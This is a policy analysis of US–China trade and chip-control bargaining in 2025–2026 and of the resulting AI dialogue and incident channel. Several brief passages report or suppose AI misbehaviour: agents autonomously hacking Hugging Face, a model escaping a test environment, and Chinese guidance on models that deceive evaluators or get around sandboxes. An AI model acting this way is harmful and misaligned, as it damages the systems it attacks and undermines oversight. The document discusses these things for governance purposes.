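Donald Trump put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods on 4 February 2025, citing fentanyl and immigration, and doubled it a month later, according to the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*. On 2 April he announced a further "reciprocal" tariff of 34% on China. Beijing matched it two days later, and the rates then climbed almost daily. On 9 April alone, a US total of 104% took effect, China announced 84%, and Trump raised the reciprocal tariff to 125%, according to a calendar kept by CFR, a US think tank. Adding the earlier 20% brought the US total to 145%, according to China Briefing's *Trump Raises Tariffs on China to 145%* (2025), while China stopped at 125%.

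On 4 April Beijing also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including samarium, terbium and dysprosium. Manufacturers use these metals in powerful magnets for weapons, aircraft and green energy equipment. The official reasons were national security and non-proliferation, according to the IEA's *Export controls on certain medium and heavy rare earth items* (2025). But in the state-run China Daily, *China strikes back with rare earth curbs, new tariffs* (Cheng and Ma, 2025) presented the controls as a countermeasure to Trump's tariffs. This discrepancy led to a separate dispute within weeks.

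On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for Chinese buyers, to stay within US export limits. The new rule also covered any chip that could exchange data with its memory or with other chips as fast as the H20. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. In its results, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

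### Geneva and London

After talks in Geneva on 10–12 May, the two governments cut their tariffs for 90 days. The US rate fell from 145% to 30% and China's from 125% to 10%, according to RNZ (2025). The 30% included the 20% fentanyl tariff, which the law firm Fredrikson (2025) noted was separate from the deal.

China had also agreed to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures, and Washington thought this included the rare-earth controls. Beijing replied that those controls concerned military uses of the minerals and so were consistent with the agreement. *London Calling*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the truce then weakened. Beijing objected to new US guidance restricting the use of Huawei's chips worldwide. Washington announced that it would revoke Chinese students' visas and restricted exports of jet engines, ethane and chip-design software. CNN reported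 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result "mutual-assured annoyance" and told CNBC that these were countermeasures to China's slow delivery of magnets.

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London the following week. China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to lift its latest restrictions. By early July the US government had told the makers of chip-design software that they could sell to China again, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*.

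CSIS considered the American approach new. The Biden administration had treated export controls as a permanent policy that China would have to accept, while the Trump administration had imposed controls that it seemed ready from the start to lift.

### The H20 returns, for a fee

On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would soon be able to sell the H20 in China again. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025)). A month earlier he had denied to Congress that the London deal was a quid pro quo and cited the H20 restriction as evidence that Washington was tightening its controls. Fortune (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry had already described an exchange in which it would approve export applications and the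 United States would "in turn" lift restrictions. Lutnick later said that Washington had offered to allow H20 sales in return for looser Chinese controls on magnets (Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025)).

The officials may have made the decision sound more planned than it was. In April the government had told Nvidia the restriction would last indefinitely, and after the London talks CSIS still thought the main chip controls were not negotiable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump a few days before the reversal. Bessent also argued that a ban would mostly hurt Nvidia, because Huawei and others already made an equivalent chip. The trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying probably both contributed.

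In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) reports that Trump told reporters he had asked for 20% because he was "giving you a release". Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) quotes the Treasury secretary calling the arrangement a "beta test" for other industries.

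Critics in both parties had opposed the H20's return, and the fee brought new objections. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the fee an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids, and warned against risking security for revenue. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said, "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". Both comments appear in Fortune's *We negotiated a little deal* (2025).

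On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). Officials also urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work (Bloomberg, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). In September the regulator told Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for a different Nvidia chip (Bloomberg, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025). Nvidia's H20 sales in its third quarter were about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). That is about 1% of its H20 sales in the part-quarter before the April rule.

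### The October rare-earth rules

The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the tariff truce for another 90 days from 12 August. The truce nearly collapsed before the 90 days were over.

On 29 September the US Commerce Department closed a gap in the Entity List, its trade blacklist. A listed company could previously buy restricted goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. Beijing said this "Affiliates Rule" affected thousands of Chinese companies.

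Ten days later, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced export controls that applied outside China. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export certain magnets, or components containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the item's value, or $10 of a $10,000 component. Officials would review applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses, and would normally reject those for foreign military users.

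The notice closely resembled the US chip controls. It applied to goods made abroad, singled out advanced chips and AI, and included a 50% ownership test like the one Washington had just adopted. On 10 October the United States threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software. MOFCOM called this a double standard, since the US control list had more than 3,000 items and China's about 900. It also blamed a series of US restrictions in the 20 days after the Madrid trade talks in September. Each government described its own controls as security measures and the other's as aggression, as governments do in a security dilemma.

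### What the two sides agreed in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The governments published no joint text, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, so the terms have to be pieced together from each side's own account. The main accounts are the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and MOFCOM's statement on the preparatory talks in Kuala Lumpur.

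| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the 9 October controls for a year |
| Fentanyl | Cuts its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% | Stops shipping certain chemicals to North America and controls exports of others worldwide |
| Other tariffs | Keeps the "reciprocal" tariff at 10% for another year | Suspends its retaliatory tariffs |
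| Shipping | Suspends its port fees and related measures for a year | Suspends its countermeasures |
| Soybeans | No matching commitment | Buys 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year in 2026–2028 |

The accounts differ on rare earths. According to the White House, China would also issue general licences that effectively removed the controls it had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM mentioned only the October measures. Morrison Foerster considered the status of the April controls ambiguous, so the argument that followed the Geneva talks could easily return.

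Neither list includes AI safety or sales of AI chips. The White House mentions semiconductors only in China's promises to end its investigations of American chip companies and to let Nexperia's factories resume exports of older chips. Xi did raise AI with Trump. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), a summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that he named it once as an area with "good potential" for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. He did not mention AI's dangers, and the summary records no reply from Trump on the subject.

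### How mutual dependence produced a truce

Each government had found something that the other could not quickly replace. New rare-earth mines and refineries take years to build, and CSIS points out that much of the expertise is in China. China needed American chip-design software and jet engines, and Huawei could make only a small fraction of the AI chips that Nvidia could. Each government could therefore do serious damage to the other but could not shield its own companies from retaliation.

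The truce also required little trust between the two governments. A manufacturer knows within weeks whether its magnets have arrived, and a government can restore a suspended control almost at once. Most of the Busan terms were one-year suspensions, which the two governments later extended, so neither gave up its means of pressure. A promise about AI safety would be much harder to enforce this way, because a secret training run would not cause a shortage that the other side would notice.

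The truce is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that the US–China contest is an obstacle to AI safety governance, since the two governments reached an agreement only three weeks after their most threatening exchange of the year. But much of the agreement reversed measures they had taken since February. A government can impose a new tariff and then remove it in a deal without giving up anything it had before the dispute, whereas limits on AI development would require each country to make real changes to what it does.

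Depending on each other also gives both countries a reason to become self-reliant. CSIS warned after the London talks that each was learning to hold on to all its leverage, and that using it encouraged self-reliance. In a study of the H20 decision, the research firm Rhodium Group found that Trump's aim of keeping China reliant on American AI technology clashed with China's aim of ending that reliance. If China makes enough good chips, or the United States finds other sources of rare earths, one side will have less reason to keep the truce.

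### A tariff cut for controls on fentanyl chemicals

The fentanyl terms went beyond undoing trade restrictions. Washington wanted China to stop exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. China promised to do so, and the United States halved its fentanyl tariff from 10 November. This was the closest the two governments came in 2025 to the linkage that some people propose for AI.

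Washington granted half of the relief immediately and kept the other half as an incentive for China to follow through. This design avoided one of the mistakes of Jackson–Vanik, in which Congress reduced Moscow's reward before Moscow had complied.

It is hard to say how much the tariff achieved. Beijing first retaliated with tariffs and export controls in February and more in March, and made the promise only in late October, as part of a package that also ended the threat of a 100% tariff. The White House account describes what China will do about the chemicals, while MOFCOM's refers only to a consensus on "anti-drug cooperation". The terms show that pressure helped to produce a promise, but not that it reduced the supply of fentanyl.

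Fentanyl was also easier to negotiate over than AI. Washington had tied the tariff to the drug from the start, so Beijing knew what might get the tariff lifted. An agreement can list the chemicals by name, and Chinese customs officers can stop a shipment at the port. An equivalent demand on AI would have to specify which models need testing, for which dangers, and what a government must do if a model fails. AI should be easier in one respect, though, because an AI disaster could harm both countries, while the fentanyl Washington complained about harms mainly Americans.

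### The H200 decision

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China. The US government would take 25%, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and that Xi had "responded positively". Trump announced no Chinese concession in return. Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and the coming Rubin generations, remained off limits.

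Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Washington charged its 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China, possibly to avoid the constitutional objection to an export tax.

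Washington could evidently attach detailed conditions to chip sales and make Chinese companies accept them. It could have asked buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report serious accidents, but no such condition appears on the list.

Beijing again limited the imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, Financial Express reports. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026. On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

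### Why nobody bargained over AI safety

The simplest explanation for the lack of AI safety terms in the truce is that neither government asked for them. Senator Shaheen (2025) asked Lutnick in a letter what, "if anything", the administration had sought from China in return for relaxing US chip controls. Lutnick had already partly answered when he told a reporter that the chips went into the trade deal "with the magnets", a remark that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) quoted in a letter of protest. Some people outside government called in 2025 for the trade talks to lead to an AI safety treaty, but the new administration had little interest in AI safety and was unlikely to make a concession to get one.

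China had leverage too, but there is no sign that it asked for safety commitments in return for rare earths. Xi promoted a different kind of AI governance. Two days after meeting Trump, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could set rules for the technology, according to LexisNexis' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC*. The United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. Chinese officials had reportedly shown little concern about runaway AI at the 2024 talks, so neither government was pressing for an agreement on the gravest risks.

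The administration's view of chips as commercial goods made a safety bargain even less likely. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" and described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip (Rabello, 2025). If every sale strengthens the American position, Washington has little reason to withhold chips until China makes a safety promise, and it can take a share of the revenue instead.

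The Biden administration had called the same controls a "new strategic asset", according to Bloomberg's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025), and had kept them out of its talks on AI risk. Trump's officials were willing to negotiate over chips but did not want a safety agreement. As a result, neither administration tested whether China would accept safety commitments in return for chips.

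Beijing would probably not have offered much for the H20, since it was telling its companies to avoid the chip. It might have offered more for Blackwell chips, which Trump withheld. Allowing H20 sales again also weakened Washington's position in any later bargain. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, said China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". Washington had dropped an "indefinite" restriction after three months, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect to get better chips by waiting or by restricting another mineral, without promising anything on AI safety.

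## The 2026 summits and the AI incident channel

In April 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, announced Claude Mythos but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into computer systems. The Trump administration had let Biden's dialogue with Beijing on AI risk lapse, but within weeks of the announcement it was trying to arrange its own. In September the two governments held a first session and agreed to create an incident channel.

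### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had alarmed both governments and prompted quiet discussions about an emergency line. People in government and industry saw the model as a cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals. American and Chinese computers run much of the same software, so a criminal group with such a model could harm either country, regardless of which had built it. Jake Sullivan, who had failed to interest Trump's incoming team in AI talks, said its attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

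Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw less of a change. He told the same newspaper there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they thought the winner of the race would take everything. A senior administration official said on 10 May that the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but not AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, an analysis in the newsletter AI Safety in China. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between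 the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Neither government published an agenda for the talks. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider range of subjects. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after eighteen weeks.

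The leaders created two bodies in Beijing, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* notes that the Board of Trade deals only with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room". The AI dialogue therefore had a mandate from both presidents but no obvious body to host it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

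In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how this and other incidents added to calls for independent safety tests and common standards.

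Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempt. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the team used an open-source Chinese model instead.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the US government was behind the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May that governments might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and proposed a way to communicate about such incidents. In September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it was remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks while incidents multiplied.

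### From New York to Washington

The talks finally began on 20 September, when Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Tariffs were also on the agenda. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026).

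The next day he called the proposal an "incident line". The two sides would then define shared protocols for uncontrollable agents and for cyber and biological weapons held by non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is a short statement about trade that ends with one sentence on AI and does not mention incidents or a line.

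Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of what the leaders had agreed. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

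| Subject | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The lists match much more closely than the two accounts of the 2025 trade deal did, so negotiators had probably agreed on the wording. The main difference is Trump's preferred name for the technology. He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry did not confirm this. It "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "AI".

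By researchers' usual definition of "superintelligence", nothing that has happened so far, including the Hugging Face intrusion, would qualify as an SI incident. Neither government seems to intend the term so narrowly, but officials may have to use the channel in a hurry, and they would be better off with a term that both sides use the same way.

### Which incidents, whose call and what obligation

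*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. The Chinese list does not define one either. In New York, Bessent had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security, but neither side's sentence about the channel includes that condition. The July intrusion involved one private company's agents and another private company's platform, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether it would count.

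Near misses would be even harder to report. If a model escaped from a test environment and its developer caught it before it did any damage, a rival government would learn something useful from a report, but the report might also reveal what the developer was building and how well it could control the model. Coe and Vaynman argue that states have avoided arms control for the same reason.

Neither sentence names an office to make or answer a call. The US–Soviet hotline agreement of 1963 at least obliged each government to keep the line working. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The US and Chinese militaries also agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI system on a warship or drone malfunctioned, officials would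 have to decide which line to use.

Companies will often know about an incident before any government does. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism did not involve the private sector. Without a domestic rule that makes developers report accidents quickly, officials may have nothing to tell the other side even if the channel works.

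The governments agreed to establish the channel but set no deadline for doing so, no binding duty to report incidents and no penalty for failing to report them. This may not matter much for an accident that crosses the border. If an American AI agent damages Chinese computers, Washington has a strong reason to explain quickly that it did not order an attack. But a government gains little by admitting an accident that stays inside its own country, and doing so may embarrass one of its leading companies.

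Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the mechanism does not require trust in advance, because it is based on vulnerabilities both countries share. He wants the two sides to name points of contact, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. They still had to negotiate all of this when Xi went home.

### The same dangers in Chinese guidance

Chinese delegates at the 2024 Geneva talks treated loss of control as a remote problem, but by the summer of 2026 Chinese regulators and standards bodies were taking it more seriously. The best evidence is version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators, or break out of test environments, three dangers that also worry American safety researchers. In it, TC260 also asks developers to check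 a model's safety during training.

The framework is only guidance. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that it gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to watch a model being trained. China's binding rules for generative AI include duties during training, and regulators can inspect a developer's data and algorithms. But those duties fall on companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. A developer that only releases a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can download and run, may not clearly count as offering a service.

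TC260 also published a guide to using AI agents securely in July, and on 18 September, two days before the New York session, it opened a consultation on a guide to building them. On 1 September China's internet regulator warned that frontier models might get around sandboxes, the controlled environments that limit what an AI system can reach.

Chinese diplomats, not a standards committee, negotiate with Washington, and they may still put other subjects first. *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke after the Washington summit of preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, a phrase that fits criminal use better than AI agents escaping control. But Xi, standing beside Trump, did speak of keeping AI "always under human control". American officials who raise loss of control can now cite China's own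 guidance, which would have been useful in Geneva.

### Why the talks revived

The timing of the change is consistent with alarm about Mythos. Administration officials gave that alarm as the reason, and Sullivan, who had no motive to flatter his successors, also dated the change to the weeks after the announcement. CICIR, a Chinese foreign policy think tank, also cited Mythos in a 13 May essay that warned of loss of control and urged China and the United States to lead on governance.

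But some Chinese experts had wanted talks before Mythos existed. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in Munich in February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. So Mythos probably did more to change minds in Washington than in Beijing. The four-month wait after the Beijing summit suggests that neither government was alarmed enough to set aside other business.

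Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who was at the Geneva talks, points to China's shortage of compute. He told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists "were impressed by the [Mythos] model to the point of despair", and that leaders of top Chinese labs had complained about the shortage even before Mythos appeared, with some saying they might never catch up. Many Chinese AI services were rationing access for lack of computing power, according to *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*, a Reuters report in The Standard. On this view, Beijing agreed to talk because it was weak, and might use its weakness to ask for concessions. The Los Angeles Times describes that as a familiar pattern in Chinese diplomacy.

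If compute were the main reason, chips should have been central to the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after the May summit, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". Greer had some reason to downplay the subject because many in Congress oppose selling advanced chips to China. His statement also does not cover the September talks. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in Washington, but the Chinese list of outcomes contains no chip concession.

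China's behaviour over the H200 also weakens this explanation. By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none. Greer said the decision to allow the imports was China's, and Chinese policymakers were worried about depending on American suppliers. A government desperate for compute would presumably have taken those chips first. China was also short of compute in 2024, when its delegates came to Geneva and agreed to nothing. The shortage gives Beijing a reason to care how fast American AI advances, but it does little to explain why talks resumed in 2026.

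The trade negotiations explain the form the talks took. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury secretary led it, opposite China's chief trade negotiator. *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), from the Chinese state radio channel 总台环球资讯广播, reported that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the economic and trade consultation mechanism". That may be why Chinese officials called it the first, despite the 2024 talks in Geneva.

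Those negotiators already knew each other, and the truce gave them a reason to keep meeting, so they could add AI to a session they would hold anyway. But much the same channel had existed through five rounds of trade talks in 2025, and nobody used it for AI safety. A government had to want to raise the subject, and Mythos seems to have made one want to.

This is the best evidence so far for the part of the opportunity claim about diplomatic channels. A trade war led to regular meetings, which made it easier to talk about AI. But the evidence does not support the idea that the chip controls themselves pushed the two governments together. An advance in AI changed Washington's mind, and that advance could have happened without the controls.

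### Accusations, export orders and Trump's "guardrail"

Relations over AI also worsened in other ways during these months. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. On 8 September three US government agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and alleged that the distillation campaigns probably took place with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

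The dispute matters for the chip controls because a laboratory that copies a model's abilities needs less compute than one that develops them itself. Some people in the US government fear that China could make up for its chip shortage this way, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Distillation also matters for safety. According to the April memo, distillers deliberately strip out the original model's security protocols. If so, dangerous abilities could spread to models that lack the original developer's safeguards, giving the two governments a common problem to discuss. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects distillation to come up at later meetings. But Washington has presented it mainly as theft, so a Chinese delegate who discusses the missing safeguards may seem to be admitting the theft.

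Meanwhile, the US government had begun to use export controls on AI models as well as chips, with a June order on Anthropic's models. Officials can use the same law to hold back a dangerous model or to deny a useful one to a rival, and the Chinese government cannot easily tell which they are doing.

Some American safety proposals also openly aim to preserve an American lead. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development at the frontier, independent evaluators inside AI companies, a block on chip sales to China and restrictions on distillation. He warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Asked about the essay two days later, China's Foreign Ministry criticised "threat narratives" and took no position on slowing down. Zhao told The Indian Express that when a safety proposal also aims to preserve an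 American lead, Beijing is likely to weigh its competitive effects along with its safety benefits.

Trump was also reluctant to slow down. KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit* reports that he said in September that "whoever wins in AI, wins". On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Bessent, who had just proposed the incident line, complained that AI companies warned of a 10% risk of catastrophe while lobbying for protection from lawsuits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

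None of this stopped the talks. The New York session took place 12 days after the distillation accusations, and the summit followed within the week. This counts against the claim that rivalry rules out all cooperation on AI safety, but it is consistent with the milder claim that rivalry limits cooperation, because an incident channel was about the most that either president could accept. The channel doesn't restrict companies or slow AI development, so Trump could agree to it while rejecting new rules, and Xi could do so while asking for chips.

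Running the dialogue through the trade negotiators also has a drawback. If the trade truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI safety would be the same people fighting over tariffs and rare earths. In Washington the two presidents extended the truce by only two months beyond its 10 November expiry, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) and Mint. MacCarthy and Schonander list the relationship between the dialogue and chip export controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

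## New chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The same day a US rule took effect that could cut Chinese companies off from as much as a quarter of their computing power. Two months earlier the two governments had agreed to set up an AI incident channel, which Beijing could have abandoned in protest at the rule. The timing makes November 2026 the most direct test so far of whether safety talks can survive a major tightening of the chip controls.

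The political background was a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom US security services reportedly suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an accusation Beijing called groundless, and returned 11 days later with Trump's help, according to Mint.

### The remote-access rule

Washington had known since at least 2023 that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. A Biden-era rule would have restricted this, but the Trump administration shelved it in May 2025. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a replacement. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

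The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies from China, or certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is the US measure of a chip's power, and the threshold is 2,500 times the score at which a single chip first needed a licence in 2022. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates the threshold to about 760 Nvidia H100s. Frontier models need far more chips than that, so the rule also covers much smaller operations.

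Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting 500 chips in each of ten buildings that share the work. The rule also applies to chips already installed, so a data centre in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers needs permission to lease them to a Chinese company later. It covers companies outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and middlemen who train or provide models for them. If a data centre refuses to answer questions about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

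Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because officials think smugglers are likely to divert chips from those countries. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

The main exemption for Chinese customers is for commercial recommender systems. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes these as systems that choose which products, services or videos to show a user, based on data such as past purchases and searches. They must not generate content, and companies must tell BIS that they are using the exemption. The exemption could still matter a great deal, because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both recommends videos and builds advanced AI models. ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance is probably the short-video company that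 provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres serving Chinese customers in Johor, Malaysia. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not yet cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States, though it expects BIS to address this.

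Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS said that some of these operators must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it would judge requests case by case (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). An operator that continues without a licence risks fines, criminal charges or being added to a trade blacklist. Some operators cannot count on the 90 days, because BIS considers that earlier rules already restricted some rental arrangements (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026).

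### How much compute is at stake

The most widely quoted estimates come from an October report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Mint gives the report's figures for 2026, and The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives its forecasts, which predate the rule.

| Source of Chinese AI compute | Share in 2026 | Forecast share at the end of 2027, without the new rule |
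|---|---|---|
| Remote access to data centres abroad | 24% | Nearly a third |
| Smuggled chips | About 22% | 7% |

The forecast does not mean that the new rule will stop smuggling, and it may not measure quite the same thing as the 2026 figures. The Russian technology site ServerNews, summarising a newspaper article on the report, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million at the end of 2027. On those totals, smuggled compute would fall from about 1 million H100-equivalents to about 600,000 in little more than a year, which is odd because chips normally last several years.

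Other estimates differ. ChinaTalk's November model attributes about a fifth of China's compute to remote access, compared with more than a third in its April estimate. ChinaTalk considers the rented chips more valuable than their share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips do. Of the compute that could train the most advanced models, it estimates that a third is rented, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, less than half of its middle estimate for smuggling. All these figures are rough, but by any of them the rule threatens a large part of the compute that Chinese developers use for their best models.

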